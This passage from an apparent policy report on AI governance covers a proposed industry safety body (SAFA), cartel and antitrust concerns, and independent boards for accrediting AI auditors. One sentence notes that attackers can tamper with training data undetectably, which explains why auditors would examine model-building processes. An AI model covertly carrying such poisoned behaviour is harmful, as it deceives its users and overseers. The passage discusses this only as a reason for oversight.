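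Companies that write their own rules may also settle on weak ones. For example, three developers might have to agree on a deadline for reporting serious incidents, when the first could report within three days, the second within ten and the third within 30. If all three have to consent, the deadline will probably be 30 days. A majority vote would produce ten. Public members with votes might push it down to three, which is one reason to give them a majority on the board.

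At the G7 summit in June, the companies had already offered to share responsibility for setting standards with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society joined the process and could enforce the results. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and bar all industry funding for defining what counts as "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay only for shared testing tools, and evaluation would be run and funded separately.

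That rule may be stricter than necessary if the money comes from a compulsory levy that an independent body controls. If SAFA starts with voluntary contributions instead, its founders should at least commit to several years of funding.

### Smaller firms and the charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has made the sharpest attack on the plan. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accused the dominant American developers of forming a cartel in the name of safety. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wants the public and governments to write them in consultation with industry.

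Gomez compares the plan to the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold. It officially recognised three rating agencies but didn't publish criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were again only three, because mergers had absorbed the few newcomers. Companies paid for the ratings of the securities they issued, and the agencies gave their top grade to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

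This is a good warning for anyone who sets qualifications for AI auditors. If SAFA approved three auditors and kept its reasons private, it could create the same protected market and the same dependence on clients' fees. Public control alone wouldn't prevent this, because a government agency created the barrier in Gomez's example. The better remedy is to publish the qualifications, let any auditor apply and give reasons for each rejection.

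Cohere also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with SAFA's founders and its safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded. Its objection could still be right. 李 reports that some people in the industry share the concern and fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, so they should have a say before the founders settle the rules. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the blog AI Central, makes a similar complaint about the White House accord, whose signatories would have a head start if Congress turned it into law.

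A private standard can keep out a competitor. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many local governments adopt as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. It lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. If SAFA's founders controlled the votes, they could write a test that suited their own products and present it as a safety requirement.

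### What competition law allows

Current and former enforcers have said that American competition law leaves room for companies to cooperate on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Companies can probably share descriptions of model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques on similar terms.

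The legal risk grows when rivals discuss release dates, investment in training or how fast to develop new models, because agreements on these can restrict output. The coordinated slowdown is therefore the part of Hassabis's proposal most likely to cause legal trouble. Common testing rules are safer, though they could still be illegal if they shut out competitors.

Some developers have asked for an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that established companies would use it to keep rivals out. The Justice Department offered to meet with developers and was considering new guidance. But such guidance binds only the agency that issues it, so customers or state attorneys general could still sue.

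Existing legal protections are only partial, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. One of them, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, can limit the damages a standards organisation pays, but only if the organisation uses an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. The protection doesn't cover the companies that take part. SAFA therefore has a legal reason, as well as a political one, to give Cohere and others a real voice.

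Government supervision can also protect a self-regulatory body from competition lawsuits. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that investors couldn't use competition law to challenge the fixed commissions that stock exchanges then set, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. SAFA would give up the chance of a similar defence by starting without a supervisor.

### Independent audit standards boards

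Manheim and colleagues want an independent board to maintain AI audit standards. They argue that industry-led standards lack credibility, and that even good standards go out of date so quickly that a standards body would have to keep revising them.

In less than a year, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's underlying model and added the ability to interpret and create images, so an audit standard written for the original product would have missed most of the new risks. Software built around a model can change the risks too. AutoGPT, released in early 2023, linked several copies of a model together so that they could pursue a plan with many steps. Before then, many people had assumed that models which only produced text couldn't carry out long projects.

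The proposed board would have three broad aims. The first is to get auditors to examine how a company builds a model as well as the finished product, because an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that no one can detect by testing the model afterwards. The second is to promote a safety culture, in which staff take risks seriously and feel able to report them. Aviation audits already ask employees how important safety is to their work. The third is to give auditors the authority to respond to new dangers, instead of tying them to a fixed procedure.

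The case for the board rests mostly on comparisons with aviation, nuclear power, accounting and medicines, where independent bodies maintain the rules. Manheim and colleagues don't measure how much those bodies improved safety. They also recognise that the industry could capture a board, so that the board served the companies it was supposed to hold to account.

Auditors who use their own judgement may reach different verdicts on the same model, so the board could split each audit into a fixed part and an open part, as in a cross-audit. It could update the common tests in the fixed part every few months. Auditors would state in each report which version of the tests they used, so that readers compare only results from the same version.

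Someone also has to check that auditors follow the standards. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, the board that inspects American accounting firms. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Auditors could earn different grades of accreditation and extra endorsements for specialist work. For example, an auditor good at testing for cyber risks wouldn't automatically be allowed to judge how well an AI lab guards against biological ones.

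Such a body would have few audits from which to judge each auditor. There are so few frontier developers that an auditor might complete only five audits in a year. Suppose an auditor overlooks a serious fault in one audit out of five. If the supervisor repeated ten of its audits and always spotted such faults, it would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one failure. With only five audits, the chance would be about 67%. The supervisor should therefore repeat the most important parts of every audit at first, and give auditors practice models with planted faults to see what they miss.

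Illinois needs a common auditing standard by 2028, when its compulsory audits begin. If no credible body has written the "generally accepted auditing standards" that its law relies on by then, each auditor will have to decide what the phrase means, and developers will be free to hire whichever auditor interprets it most leniently.
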